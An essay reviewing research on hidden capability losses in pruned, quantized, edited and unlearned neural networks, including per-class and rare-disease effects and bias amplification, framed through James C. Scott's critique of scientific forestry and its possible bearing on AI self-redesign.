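# Hidden capability loss in pruned, compressed, edited and unlearned neural networks, and what it implies for self-redesign

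## How trained networks are altered, and the analogy with planned redesign

An artificial neural network is a computer program that turns an input, such as a photograph or text, into an output through a long series of multiplications and additions. The numbers it multiplies by are called weights. Each weight belongs to a connection between two units and sets how strongly the value of one unit (its activation) affects the value of the next. Units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of each layer are the inputs to the next. A training procedure sets the weights automatically. It starts with random values, measures the network's average error on a large set of examples, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce that error, repeating the last two steps many thousands of times. The result is a file of numbers, billions of them in a large language model, with no labels to show what each one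 does.

Engineers nonetheless change these files after training. They shrink networks to run them on cheaper hardware, correct facts that have gone out of date, and remove material that a model should not have learned. They then test the changed network on a few benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions with known answers. If the aggregate score, or headline benchmark, does not drop much, they usually treat the new network as equivalent to the old one. Many experiments have found losses that this check misses, on rare inputs, on difficult tasks, or in behaviour that nobody thought to test. Other experiments looked for such losses and found none, or found an improvement.

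These results matter for self-redesign as well as for the cost of running models. The political scientist James C. Scott argued that states which rebuilt forests, farms and cities according to a few simple measures wrecked things the measures left out. An AI agent able to rewrite its own weights could do the same to itself. Whether the experiments on altered networks give any reason to expect this depends on what the experimenters removed in each case and what they tested afterwards.

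### Four kinds of alteration

Pruning means setting some of a trained network's weights to zero, or removing whole units, layers or blocks. Sparsity is the share of weights set to zero. Zero weights add nothing to the network's sums, so hardware that can skip them does less computation. Engineers often follow pruning with recovery training, which is meant to restore what the network lost. The usual test for an image classifier is its accuracy on photographs it did not train on. Language models are usually tested with multiple-choice questions and perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next word of ordinary text (lower is better).

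Quantization keeps every weight but stores it with fewer bits. Going from 16 bits to 4 cuts the number of values a weight can take from 65,536 to 16, so each weight is rounded to the nearest available value, usually with a separate scale for each small group of weights. This shrinks the file to roughly a quarter of its size but slightly changes nearly every weight. Some schemes also round the activations. Engineers judge quantized models by the same perplexity figures and question sets as pruned ones, and call both methods compression.

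Model editing changes a small part of a network's weights to update its answer about a chosen fact, such as who runs a company after its chief executive has left. The standard tests check whether the network gives the new answer, whether it still does so when the question is reworded, and whether its answers about neighbouring facts, such as who runs a rival company, have stayed the same. They don't measure other abilities, such as arithmetic or reading comprehension.

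Unlearning updates a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never learned some chosen data or knowledge, such as a patient's records, a copyrighted novel, or instructions for growing a pathogen. The forget set holds the examples whose influence should be removed, and the retain set holds examples on which behaviour should stay the same. Ideally, engineers would compare the updated model with one trained from scratch without the forget set. For a large model that costs too much, so they mostly just check that the updated model scores low on the forget set and high on the retain set and a general benchmark.

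### Choosing which weights to remove

Pruning ranks weights by explicit rules, which help show how a network might lose a rare ability. The simplest rule ranks weights by magnitude, |w|, and deletes the smallest, on the assumption that a weight near zero adds little to any sum. Le Cun, Denker and Solla (1990), in *Optimal Brain Damage*, called this a reasonable way to start and then set out to improve on it. Magnitude is an imperfect guide because a small weight applied to large values can matter more than a large weight applied to values near zero.

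Their replacement, which they called saliency, is the amount by which the network's error on its training examples would rise if someone deleted the weight. Deleting each weight in turn and measuring again would have taken far too long, so they estimated the rise from the shape of the error around the trained weights. If each weight i moves by a small amount δᵢ, the error E changes by

ΔE = Σ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σ hᵢᵢδᵢ² + ½ Σ hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ (over pairs i ≠ j) + smaller terms.

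Here gᵢ is the slope of the error with respect to weight i, and hᵢᵢ is its curvature, meaning how sharply the error climbs as that weight leaves its trained value. Le Cun and colleagues made the formula usable with three approximations. First, they assumed that training ends at a low point of the error, where the slopes are zero, so the g terms vanish. Second, they dropped the terms that link pairs of weights, which assumes that the harm from deleting several weights is the sum of the harms from deleting each alone. Third, they dropped the smaller terms at the end of the formula. Deleting a weight changes it by −w, so its saliency is ½·h·w².

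They tried it on a network that read handwritten digits, with 2,578 adjustable weights, about 9,300 training examples and 3,350 test examples. Deleting by saliency raised the error much less than deleting by magnitude, and deleting at random raised it too much to plot on the same chart. The predicted damage matched the real damage for about the first 800 deletions, or 30% of the weights, after which the neglected terms became significant. With retraining, they could delete about 1,500 weights, or 60%, with almost no change in error on the training or test examples.

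A second trial in the same paper is harder to interpret. After examining the saliencies of a larger digit network, with 10,000 parameters, Le Cun and colleagues removed an entire layer, which halved the parameter count. Squared error rose tenfold on the training set and by half on new examples, yet the network misclassified fewer test digits than before. Whether the removal did harm therefore depends on which of these two common measures is used, and the trial did not examine rare cases.

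For a large language model, even these second derivatives take a lot of computation. A score that needs less multiplies the size of a weight by the size of the activations that reach it, |w|·‖x‖, where ‖x‖ is the square root of the summed squares of those activations over a sample of text. The best-known version is called Wanda. The sample, called the calibration data, is often only a hundred or so passages from the web. The score corrects the obvious fault of using magnitude alone, with very little extra computation.

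All these scores can misjudge how much removing a weight will raise the network's average error. In *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, Hassibi and Stork (1992) reported that magnitude pruning and Optimal Brain Damage often remove the wrong weights by this measure, and that a method that accounts for interactions between pairs of weights can prune more for the same error. Even a score that predicted the average error exactly would have a further problem.

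### What averaging does to rare inputs

Le Cun and colleagues worked out the curvature for one input at a time and then averaged over the training set. Suppose that 1% of inputs are of some rare kind. The averaged curvature of a weight is then

h = 0.99 × h(common) + 0.01 × h(rare).

Suppose two weights have equal size. The first has a curvature of 1 on all inputs, so its average is 1. The second has a curvature of 0 on common inputs and 50 on rare ones, which make up 1% of the data, so its average is 0.5. The score rates the second weight as half as important, so pruning removes it first, although on a rare input removing it increases the error fifty times as much as removing the first would. The ranking is correct for the average error, because rare inputs are too few to contribute much to it.

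Multiplying by activations discounts rarity less steeply. Because the formula takes a square root, an activation that appears on 1% of the sample, and is as large as an always-present one when it does, gets a tenth of the score instead of a hundredth. But if a kind of text turns up in one passage out of a thousand, a random calibration sample of 128 passages will contain none of it about 88% of the time, and a connection that matters only for such text then scores near zero. Magnitude pruning uses no data when it removes weights, so rarity can affect it only through training. It is plausible that a weight that serves rare inputs gets few updates during training and may stay small for that reason, but this needs evidence.

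A weight with a low score may still survive pruning. The digit network could work without most of its weights, and if a network has enough idle weights, an engineer can reach the target sparsity without removing any that a rare input needs. Rare inputs may also depend on the same weights as common ones, which makes those weights less likely to be removed. The formulas show how rare abilities could be lost first, but we need experiments to find out how often this happens.

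The benchmark score that engineers check afterwards is also an average, so it can hide a large loss on rare cases. Suppose rare cases make up 1% of a test and pruning cuts accuracy on them from 60% to 20%. The overall score falls by only 0.4 points (1% of 40). On a test of 1,000 questions, the model now gets two of the ten rare questions right instead of six. A score of 75% on that test has a standard error of about 1.4 points (the square root of 0.75 × 0.25 ÷ 1,000), which is the typical distance between such a score and the one the same model would get on an endless supply of similar questions. The drop is less than a third of that. For a 0.4-point drop to equal two standard errors, the test would need about 47,000 questions. If the same pruning also raised accuracy on the common cases by half a point, the overall score would rise.

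Comparing the two models question by question works better than comparing totals, because luck in the choice of questions then affects both equally. Even so, if four answers change and each is as likely to improve as to worsen, all four will go from right to wrong one time in sixteen by chance. Collecting more rare cases solves this problem. With a hundred of them, a fall from 60% to 20% is more than six standard errors. A test built for these cases would therefore reveal a loss that the total score does not show. But a large body of data contains many rare kinds of input (its long tail), and someone has to think of testing each one.

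### Scott's forest

*Seeing Like a State* (Scott, 1998) takes as its model case the scientific forestry that officials developed in Prussia and Saxony between about 1765 and 1800. Wood was running short, and the treasury chiefly wanted to know how much revenue a forest's timber could yield each year. Johann Gottlieb Beckmann sent assistants walking abreast through a carefully chosen sample plot with boxes of nails in five colours, one for each size of tree. They marked every tree with a nail of the matching colour, then used the number of nails left over to work out how many trees of each size there were. Mathematicians used the volume of a cone to calculate the timber in a standard tree of each size, and checked the results against real trees. With some assumptions about growth, foresters could then draw up tables and estimate the stock and yield of a whole forest from an office.

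The tables left out nearly everything else that people did with a forest or that lived in it. Peasants fed leaves to cattle, cut twigs for bedding and fences, made medicines from bark and roots, and boiled sap for resin. The tables also omitted shrubs, mosses, insects and birds. At this stage the simplification existed only on paper and harmed nobody.

Then foresters began to make the forest resemble the tables. They cleared underbrush, dead trees and fallen branches, cut the number of species, often to one, and planted trees of the same age in straight rows. They had first brought in Norway spruce to restore overused mixed woods, but it was so profitable in its first rotation (the period from planting to felling) that few foresters went back to mixed planting. The new forest was a great success by the measures in use. It reversed the decline in the wood supply and produced uniform logs,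 and unskilled crews could manage it by following a few rules. Because a rotation could take eighty years, the success lasted longer than the careers of the people responsible for it.

Production fell with the second planting. A passage that Scott quotes puts the fall at 20 to 30 percent over two or three generations of pure spruce. Scott argues that the first spruces grew well partly because they were using up soil that the old mixed forest had built over a very long time. The foresters had cleared away litter and dead wood, which removed the material that makes new soil and the habitat of the animals that help to make it. A stand of a single species and age was also more vulnerable to storms and specialised pests. Scott grants that the full process is still imperfectly understood.

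Peasants lost grazing, food and medicines as soon as the old woods disappeared, but the yield tables didn't show this because they had never included those goods. Timber, the one thing the foresters did measure, didn't decline until about a century later. Foresters were slow to act, though by the 1880s some in Germany were warning of disease and exhausted soil in the plantations. To repair the damage, foresters put up nest boxes in place of hollow trees, reintroduced spiders, and raised ant colonies for local schoolchildren to look after. Scott calls the results mixed and points out that these repairs left the source of the problem, single-species planting, unchanged.

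### Legibility, metis and high modernism

The tables achieved what Scott calls legibility. A thing is legible when it is simple and uniform enough for an outsider to count it, compare it with others and act on it. Scott's essay *The Trouble with the View from Above* (Cato Unbound, 2010), which revisits the book's argument, gives an example from Connecticut. People in Durham call a road the Guilford Road, and people in Guilford call it the Durham Road, because each name tells residents where the road goes. But several other nearby towns also have a Durham Road, so an ambulance dispatcher can't rely on that name. The state calls the road Route 77. The local information is lost, but the number may save a life, and Scott accepts that such a trade is sometimes worth making.

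Scott uses the Greek word metis for the local, practical knowledge that legibility drops and that people can learn only through experience. A freighter captain knows navigation in general but hands the ship to a local pilot at the harbour mouth, because the pilot knows that port's shifting sandbars and odd currents. Scott argues that formal plans depend on such knowledge but cannot produce it. His best evidence is the work-to-rule strike, in which employees nearly halt production by following the official instructions exactly.

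Scott uses "high modernism" to mean the confident redesign of complex systems from above, guided by simplified measures. In the *Seeing Like a State* chapter *Authoritarian High Modernism*, he traces it to the faith in scientific progress that accompanied industrialisation from about 1830, and lists Le Corbusier, Lenin and Robert McNamara among its representatives. His thesis about disaster is narrower than summaries of the book tend to suggest. He regards simplification alone as an ordinary tool of government, as necessary to public health as to conscription. In his account, a full disaster also requires high-modernist confidence, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. His essay in Cato Unbound applies the same conclusions to large firms, except that a firm's simplifications must be profitable.

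### The analogy, and what would count against it

Nobody appears to have argued in print all the way from experiments on compressed networks to a conclusion about agents that redesign themselves. Reconstructed, the high-modernist analogy goes like this:

1. A complex order that has grown up through long adjustment relies on processes that no explicit description of it captures. (Scott argues this for forests, towns and farms.)
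2. A designer who rebuilds such an order to do well on a few explicit measures clears away whatever the measures give no credit to. (The foresters did this to undergrowth. An importance score does it to weights.)
3. A trained neural network is an order of this kind. (Here the experiments on pruned, quantized, edited and unlearned networks are the evidence.)
4. An agent that redesigns itself would have to go by explicit measures of its own working. (This is an assumption about future systems.)

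Therefore such an agent will destroy functions it does not measure, including some that it needs.

A network's abilities resemble the harbour pilot's a little in origin, which gives the third premise some surface appeal but doesn't show that the abilities are fragile. Training leaves a network with abilities that nobody wrote down as rules, and its skill with unusual inputs comes from exposure to cases. The closest published work is Farrell and Fourcade's *The Moral Economy of High-Tech Modernism* (2023), which compares Scott's high modernism with machine learning at length. It is about how algorithms classify people, though, and Farrell and Fourcade observe that machine learning strips away much less information than the old bureaucracies did. If so, an engineer with modern tests may have much more information than a table of board feet provides.

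Most of the difficulty sits in the word "will". That a redesign guided by measures *might* damage something unmeasured is hardly in doubt, and it is true of every change anyone makes to anything. The analogy is interesting only if the damage is regular, if it reaches functions that matter, and if better measurement would not easily have prevented it. Five questions, asked of each case, help to find out:

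1. What did the designers measure?
2. What did they remove?
3. What did the system lose?
4. Could they have foreseen the loss?
5. Could they repair it?

In the forest case, foresters measured timber and removed undergrowth and variety. The peasants' livelihood suffered first, and later the soil. Warnings came only after the planting, and repairs only half worked. Several findings about a network would count against the analogy. Direct tests of rare cases might show no loss above the noise floor, the amount of difference that appears between models even when nothing of substance was changed. The headline score might fall along with everything else, so that no loss was hidden. Or the removed part might have been doing harm, so that the network works better without it.

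A capability loss supports Scott's argument only if reasonable tests would have missed it, because his argument is about what measurement leaves out however diligent the official is. If an easy, explicit test would have predicted the loss, the engineers were careless, and the lesson is to measure more. Whether the loss can be repaired also matters. A network that regains its abilities after an afternoon of recovery training is in a very different position from a forest with exhausted soil. But if engineers check the recovery with the same benchmark that missed the loss, a good score is only weak evidence that the abilities have returned.

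Optimal Brain Damage is a fair first test of the analogy. Le Cun and colleagues removed 60% of the weights from a network that read handwritten digits, and measured its squared error. They accurately predicted the damage from the first half of the deletions, and after retraining, the error was almost back to where it had started. By that measure, the analogy fails. However, they did not report results separately for unusual handwriting. If one digit in a hundred was oddly formed, the test set held about 34 of them, and the network could have lost most of its ability to read those with little change in the average error. Determining what the network lost would require breaking down the errors by kind of input.

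## Pruned image classifiers and the classes they lose

ImageNet contains photographs sorted into 1,000 classes, such as canoe, cradle and fiddler crab, with 50 test photographs per class, so experimenters can count a network's errors in each class. In *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019) used it to test whether pruning lowers accuracy evenly across the classes or mainly in a few. They revised the paper in 2021, and much of the later work on image classifiers builds on their methods.

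### Thirty networks per condition

Comparing one pruned network with one unpruned network wouldn't show what pruning changed, because unpruned networks trained the same way also differ from each other. In *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) trained a ResNet-50 on ImageNet several times with the same recipe. Overall accuracy varied by about a tenth of a percentage point, but pairs of networks gave different answers on roughly 15% of the test photographs. The figure was still 14.7% when they fixed every random choice in the recipe, leaving only tiny rounding differences in the hardware. On CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy on single classes varied up to 23 times as much as overall accuracy.

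Hooker and colleagues therefore compared populations of networks. They trained 30 ResNet-50s without pruning and another 30 at each of four final sparsities (30, 50, 70 and 90%). They pruned weights gradually by magnitude during training. Removed weights kept receiving updates, so a weight could come back if removing it had been a mistake. Anything the pruned networks lacked at the end was missing despite a good deal of recovery training. Hooker and colleagues also quantized networks in three ways, without any training afterwards.

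For each class they took a network's accuracy on that class minus its accuracy overall; call this d. Welch's t-test, which compares two averages without assuming that both groups are equally spread out, then divides the shift in d by its expected random variation:

t = (mean d of pruned − mean d of unpruned) / √(s²(pruned)/30 + s²(unpruned)/30),

where s is the standard deviation of d within each group. They counted a class as affected if a value of t that far from zero would turn up at most 5% of the time by chance. A class that falls exactly as far as the average doesn't count, and a class can count for doing better than average as well as for doing worse.

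They also compared the networks' labels for individual photographs. A photograph is a "pruning identified exemplar", or PIE, if the label that the 30 pruned networks gave it most often differs from the label that the 30 unpruned networks gave it most often. The definition doesn't depend on the correct label, so the pruned networks may be right about a PIE and the unpruned ones wrong.

These are the ImageNet results. Top-1 accuracy is the share of photographs for which a network's first choice is the given label.

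| Condition | Top-1 accuracy | Affected classes (of 1,000) | PIEs (of 50,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unpruned | 76.68% | – | – |
| 30% sparsity | 76.46% | 68 | 1,819 |
| 50% sparsity | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% sparsity | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% sparsity | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit floating point (float16) | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit, dynamic range | 76.10% | 144 | 2,193 |
| 8-bit, fixed point | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

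Among the affected classes, the average loss was much larger than the average gain. Hooker and colleagues conclude that pruning preserves the overall score but makes the network worse on a small subset of classes, and that quantization does this less. On CIFAR-10, pruning never affected more than two of the ten classes, which they suspect is because the network had more weights than so simple a task needed.

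### How much of this is noise

Hooker and colleagues don't say so, but the table suggests that the 68 classes counted as affected at 30% sparsity are weak evidence of a real effect. A test with a 5% threshold gives a positive result one time in twenty when nothing has changed, so about 50 of 1,000 classes should count as affected by chance alone. The float16 row is close to a trial in which nothing changed, because storing a weight in 16 bits instead of 32 typically shifts it by less than one part in two thousand, and average accuracy moved by 0.03 points. Yet 58 classes counted as affected, only ten fewer than at 30% sparsity.

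The PIE counts look worse, with 2,019 for float16 compared with 1,819 at 30% sparsity and 2,193 at 50%. Rounding to float16 is so slight that it could hardly change the most common answer of the same 30 networks on 4% of all photographs. The float16 networks were most likely a separate set of 30, which differed from the unpruned set mainly in their random starting weights.

Images on which networks are closely split would produce such PIEs even without pruning. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained 60,000 networks on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. Of these networks, 36% classified one test image correctly and 61% classified another correctly. Suppose 60% of all networks give a photograph one label and the other 40% give it a second label. If two groups of 30 networks are drawn from this population, their most common labels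 for the photograph will differ nearly a quarter of the time. A photograph on which 95% of networks agree will almost never become a PIE this way.

Much of the result still holds. If the test catches every class that pruning really affected, plus 5% of the rest, the counts imply about 19 real cases at 30% sparsity, 126 at 50%, 339 at 70% and 618 at 90%. PIEs are two and a half times as common at 90% sparsity as under float16. The unpruned networks correctly classify only 26% of the PIEs found at 30% sparsity, but 40% of those found at 90%. So the heavily pruned networks have begun to change their answers on photographs that unpruned networks handled better, as we would expect from a real loss.

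It is harder to tell from counts how large the losses are. If d for some class varied by 4 points from one training to the next, 30 networks on each side would be enough to detect a shift of about 2 points, which is one photograph out of 50. Averaging over 30 trainings removes luck in the starting weights but not luck in the choice of those 50 photographs, and Jordan gives a reason to take the second kind of luck seriously. When he split the CIFAR-10 test images into halves, the quarter of networks that did best on one half beat the average on the other by only 0.02 points.

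The test also fits the hypothesis poorly at high sparsity. Hooker and colleagues define even damage as every class's accuracy keeping the same *ratio* to overall accuracy, but they test the *difference* between the two. At 90% sparsity, overall accuracy falls by 5.3% of its value. If every class fell by the same proportion, a class at 98% would lose 5.2 points and a class at 40% would lose 2.1. The test could then count the second class as affected, although the damage was even by their definition. Some of the 637 classes may have been counted as affected for this reason.

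The middle rows matter most for the high-modernist analogy. Engineers would notice a drop of 4 points, as at 90% sparsity. At 50% sparsity the drop is only 0.8 points, yet more than a hundred classes have probably shifted relative to the rest. An engineer could detect this hidden loss by computing accuracy for each class from the same test run, since the test photographs already carry class labels. But an average can hide changes in small groups, and the engineer also has to train enough networks to tell a real shift from luck.

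### What kind of photograph changes

Hooker and colleagues asked 85 volunteers to examine 1,230 ImageNet photographs, a balanced mix of PIEs and non-PIEs, without telling them which were which. The volunteers found the label wrong or inadequate for 20% of the PIEs and 9% of the non-PIEs. They saw more than one object in 59% of the PIEs, compared with 40% of the non-PIEs. They judged that 44% of the PIEs required a fine distinction between similar classes, such as rock crab and fiddler crab, compared with 9% of the non-PIEs. Blur and other damage were about equally common in both groups.

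These findings make PIEs a doubtful measure of harm. Many ImageNet photographs show both a canoe and a paddle, and a network that switches from one answer to the other changes its score without losing any useful ability. If the label is wrong, switching away from it is an improvement, but the test counts it as an error. Confusing two kinds of crab, however, is a real loss. Because the categories overlap, the percentages don't show how many PIEs involve a real loss. *Measure Twice, Cut Once* (2021), which proposes other measures of bias in compressed networks, also warns that not every such image represents a problem. Close calls become PIEs even without pruning, so the float16 PIEs might well have looked much the same to the volunteers. Comparing them with the PIEs from pruning would have been a useful control.

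A large network can fit almost every example in its training set, including mislabelled ones. If pruning removes its fit to the mislabelled examples, it is unclear whether the network has lost anything useful.

Vitaly Feldman's *Does Learning Require Memorization?* (2019) defines a learner as having memorised an example's label if it gives that label after training with the example but would be unlikely to after training without it. Feldman argues that memorisation may be necessary for near-best accuracy on new data, because natural data has a long tail of rare kinds of example. Suppose that 10,000 rare kinds of photograph each make up one in 100,000 of the data. Together they are a tenth of the data, yet a training set of 100,000 photographs contains about one example of each. Nothing else in the set closely resembles that example, so the network's best chance of classifying the next photograph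 of that kind correctly is to have memorised the first.

According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), Feldman and Zhang confirmed the theory for image classification, and other researchers confirmed it for text. According to the same survey, memorising can do harm when many labels are wrong, and it is unclear how far the formal results extend to typical datasets. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (2025) suggests that memorised rare features also help a network handle new combinations of them.

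If Feldman is right, weights that seem unused on common photographs may store rare ones. Hooker and colleagues conclude roughly the same from their own data, that much of a network's spare capacity seems to help it with atypical inputs. But a horse mislabelled "donkey" is also one of a kind, and the network stores it in the same way. *SoK* (2023), a review of research on memorisation, notes that mislabelled examples are statistically indistinguishable during training from useful examples of rare groups. Pruning that weakens memorisation would then remove both. Removing the mislabelled horse does no harm, and may be one reason why pruning sometimes improves performance on new data, but removing a correctly labelled horse of an unusual kind means the network will fail on similar horses.

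An experimenter who controls training can separate atypical images from mislabelled ones. In *A Tale Of Two Long Tails*, D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues (2021) built training sets in which 20% of the images were atypical, 20% had shuffled labels and the rest were ordinary. They tracked the probability a network gave to each image's label during training. With plain training, atypical and mislabelled images stayed mixed together at the low end. They then added randomly flipped and cropped versions of the images with the least certain predictions. The probabilities rose for the atypical images, which had features the network could learn, but stayed low for the mislabelled ones. The study didn't involve pruning, but its procedure could sort the training examples that pruned networks no longer fit, which would help show how much of the forgetting matters.

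### Noisy photographs

The robustness tests in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?* give stronger evidence of a hidden loss than the PIEs do. They use ImageNet-C, a set of test photographs with artificial damage such as fog, blur or specks. At 90% sparsity, accuracy on clean photographs falls by 5.3% relative to the unpruned network. It falls by 7.7% on brightened photographs and by 10.1% on photographs with altered contrast. With shot noise (a kind of grain) it falls by 29.7%, from 43.8% to 30.8%, and with impulse noise (scattered specks) by 40.1%, from 42.2% to 25.3%. At 70% sparsity, clean accuracy falls by only 2.2% but accuracy under impulse noise falls by 10.2%, so testing only on clean photographs would badly underestimate the loss on noisy ones.

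Hooker and colleagues report an even steeper fall on ImageNet-A, a set of 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because networks fail on them. At 90% sparsity, top-1 accuracy drops by a relative 60%, from 0.89% to 0.36%. That is a fall from about 67 correct photographs to 27, so the relative figure makes the loss look more important than it is. The ImageNet-C results don't have this weakness, but an explicit test can find the loss they show, since anyone can add specks to a photograph and run the network again.

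### Rare diseases

ImageNet is a poor test of how pruning affects rare classes, because its classes have roughly equal numbers of training photographs. The classes that pruning harmed there were presumably difficult ones. In collections of medical images, by contrast, thousands of patients have a common finding and a few dozen have a rare one.

Holste, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *How Does Pruning Impact Long-Tailed Multi-Label Medical Image Classifiers?*, repeated the 30-network design on two collections of chest X-rays, one with 112,120 images and the other with 257,018. They pruned finished networks by magnitude, without recovery training. They scored the networks on each disease by average precision, which is 1 if a network ranks every X-ray that shows the disease above every X-ray that doesn't. The mean score over all diseases didn't drop significantly until sparsity reached 65%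 in the smaller collection and 60% in the larger. But rare diseases tended to lose a fifth of their score at lower sparsities than common ones did. The rank correlation between a disease's frequency and the sparsity at which it lost a fifth of its score was 0.61 in the smaller collection and 0.93 in the larger, where 1 would mean that rarer diseases always reached that loss first. At 95% sparsity the rare diseases had also lost more, with a correlation of 0.75 in both collections.

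In *Understanding the Impact of Model Pruning on Long-Tail Forgetting and Explanation Reliability* (September 2026), Khalid, Saleem and colleagues tested whether this depends on the pruning method. They used 78,506 chest X-rays for training, in 20 classes, and 21,532 photographs of skin lesions, in 8 classes. The most common X-ray label appeared 44,625 times and the rarest 88 times, a ratio of 507 to 1, compared with 54 to 1 for the skin lesions. They trained two designs, ResNet-50 with 25.6 million weights and DenseNet-121 with 8.0 million, and pruned them with four methods in 5% steps up to 95% sparsity. With three random seeds each, this came to 960 configurations.

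Two of the pruning methods, magnitude and random, cut finished networks without further training. The others, SNIP and GraSP, choose what to cut before the networks learn the medical task. SNIP scores each weight by multiplying its size by the slope of the error with respect to it, and GraSP keeps the weights that best preserve the signals that drive training. Khalid and colleagues found that SNIP performed best overall. Magnitude pruning did well at low and moderate sparsity but collapsed beyond that, and random pruning did badly even at low sparsity. They acknowledge that this isn't a fair comparison of the scoring rules, because only the SNIP and GraSP networks were trained after the cut.

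Rarer classes generally lost a fifth of their score at lower sparsity than common ones, and had lost more by 95% sparsity. This held for all four methods, both designs and both collections, although individual classes broke the pattern. Khalid and colleagues conclude that pruning systematically makes networks forget rare classes. They suggest that a network trains on so many examples of common diseases that it develops several overlapping ways to recognise them, while recognising a rare disease depends on a few connections.

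That is plausible, but part of the pattern probably comes from how both medical studies measure loss. A network that guesses at random gets an average precision about equal to the share of images that carry the label. In the 2026 X-ray test set, the label "no finding" applies to 38% of images and the rarest label to 0.26%. Suppose, for illustration, that an unpruned network scores 0.60 on the common label and 0.10 on the rare one. If pruning reduced it to guessing on both, its score would fall by 37% on the common label and by 97% on the rare one, even though it had lost all its ability to detect either. The measure of which label is lost first has the same fault. In this example, a one-fifth drop in score means losing more than half of the margin above guessing on the common label, but only about a fifth of it on the rare one. Subtracting the guessing score before computing the loss would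 correct for this, and until someone does so, the correlations overstate how unequal the damage is.

One result from Holste and colleagues doesn't depend on this measure. They listed the 5% of test X-rays on which pruned and unpruned networks ranked the diseases most differently, and found the five rarest classes in that list 3 to 15 times as often as in the rest. Any two groups of networks would produce such a list, even without pruning, so a comparison between two unpruned groups would make the result more convincing. Six radiologists who looked at 240 of the X-rays fully agreed with the label for 55% of the listed ones and 57.5% of the others, a difference well within chance. Wrong labels therefore don't seem to explain why the rankings differed most on the listed X-rays.

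Both teams summarise performance with a mean over classes, in which a disease with 88 training images counts as much as one with 10,000. This gives rare diseases far more weight than plain accuracy does. A doctor buying such a system could ask for this mean or for the score on each disease. However, no score can measure the loss of a condition that has no label. As with the foresters' tables, somebody had to decide what to count, in this case 20 findings.

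Khalid and colleagues also tested whether pruning damages the heat maps that doctors sometimes use to see which parts of an image led to a network's answer. These maps could go wrong even if the answers stay the same. They are usually drawn from gradients, which measure how the answer would respond to small changes inside the network. In a ResNet-50 for X-rays, 29% of these gradients were close to zero before pruning. At 95% sparsity, the share was 30% with SNIP and practically 100% with magnitude pruning, which made the maps useless. But the magnitude-pruned network's score had also collapsed, so an engineer would already have rejected it. The damage to the maps didn't consistently depend on how common the disease was.

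### Bias against groups of people

Some groups of people also appear less often than others in training data. In *Characterising Bias in Compressed Models*, Hooker, Moorosi and colleagues (2020) trained a small network to label celebrities in photographs as blond or not blond. Blond women made up 14% of the training set and blond men only 0.85%. Pruning to 95% sparsity lowered overall accuracy from 94.7% to 93.4%. Relative to the unpruned network, the rate at which people were wrongly labelled blond rose by 49.5% for men and 6.3% for women. The researchers conclude that compression amplifies existing bias against underrepresented groups.

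Their own figures allow a different emphasis. The 49.5% rise for men took their rate from 0.93% to about 1.4%, while the rate for women went from 4.1% to 4.4%. These are errors on people who are not blond, and men without blond hair are among the most common people in the data. The rare group is blond men, and unpruned networks already failed to recognise 62.7% of them. Pruning raised that to about 67.9%, while the failure rate for blond women rose from 19.1% to about 26.8%. Blond men lost fewer percentage points than blond women but a larger share of what the network could recognise before, about 14% against 9.5%. Total error rose by almost the same proportion for both sexes. The evidence of harm is stronger for age, where error rose by 36% for older people and 21% for younger ones.

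In *Bias in Pruned Vision Models*, Iofinova, Peste and Alistarh (2023) trained networks for longer on the same faces and used a better pruning procedure, which ranks all of a network's weights together instead of layer by layer. Their main networks predicted 40 attributes at once. Accuracy rose from 90.4% in the unpruned networks to 91.3% at 95% sparsity and 91.5% at 99%.

They measured bias amplification. Suppose men are 80% of the people in the test photographs who have a double chin, but 85% of those the network labels as having one. The bias amplification is then 0.05, which is close to what they found for that attribute without pruning. Pruning did not substantially increase bias amplification up to about 90% sparsity. It rose slightly between 90 and 95%, and more clearly above 95%. Accuracy in that last range was better than the original network's, so an engineer relying on it would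 have had no reason to check for bias.

The number of attributes a network was trained to predict affected bias amplification about as much as pruning did. When Iofinova and colleagues trained a network to predict a single attribute, as in the blond-hair experiment, amplification was already high before pruning. For whether a face is oval, amplification with respect to men was 0.15 in the single-attribute network and 0.04 in the network that learned all 40 attributes. Pruning hardly changed the single-attribute network's figure. An unpruned network trained on one attribute was roughly as biased as a 99.5%-sparse network trained on all 40.

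This loss was also fairly easy to foresee, since the amplification of each attribute before pruning accounts for 73% of the variation in amplification at the highest sparsities. Iofinova and colleagues tried two repairs. They first adjusted the cut-off between yes and no for each attribute, because pruned networks give the less common answer too rarely. They set each cut-off so that the answers matched the true proportions in a separate set of faces. This almost eliminated the bias up to 90% sparsity, without using any information about sex or age. For sparser networks, they corrected the answers on the photographs where the *unpruned* network had been least certain, which can be identified before pruning. Correcting 5% of the answers reduced average amplification at 99.5% sparsity by 23%, and correcting 10% reduced it by 35%.

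## Pruned language models that lose stored facts and difficult tasks first

An experimenter can count an image classifier's losses class by class, but a language model has no fixed list of classes. It uses the same weights to answer trivia questions, translate, write code and find details in its prompt (the text a user gives it), so an experimenter has to decide how to divide up these abilities before asking which ones pruning harms first. Two papers from 2023 divided them differently. One separated facts the model has to supply itself from facts it can find in the prompt, and the other separated easy tasks from difficult ones.

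### Facts in the weights and facts in the prompt

In *The Cost of Down-Scaling Language Models*, Jin, Clement and colleagues (2023) tested pruned models on three versions of a question-answering task. In the closed-book version, the model sees only the question, such as who wrote *The Eagle Has Landed*, and must answer from what it stored in its weights during training. In the open-book version, the prompt also includes a passage that names the author, Jack Higgins. The model could still answer this version from its weights, so the overriding version supplies a passage with a made-up answer and counts only that answer as correct.

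Another set of tasks requires almost no world knowledge. The prompt lists 32 rows of four random whole numbers, each labeled by a hidden rule, and the model has to label a new row. Researchers call this in-context learning because the model learns the task from the prompt without changing its weights. Jin and colleagues count open-book and overriding questions as simple cases of it.

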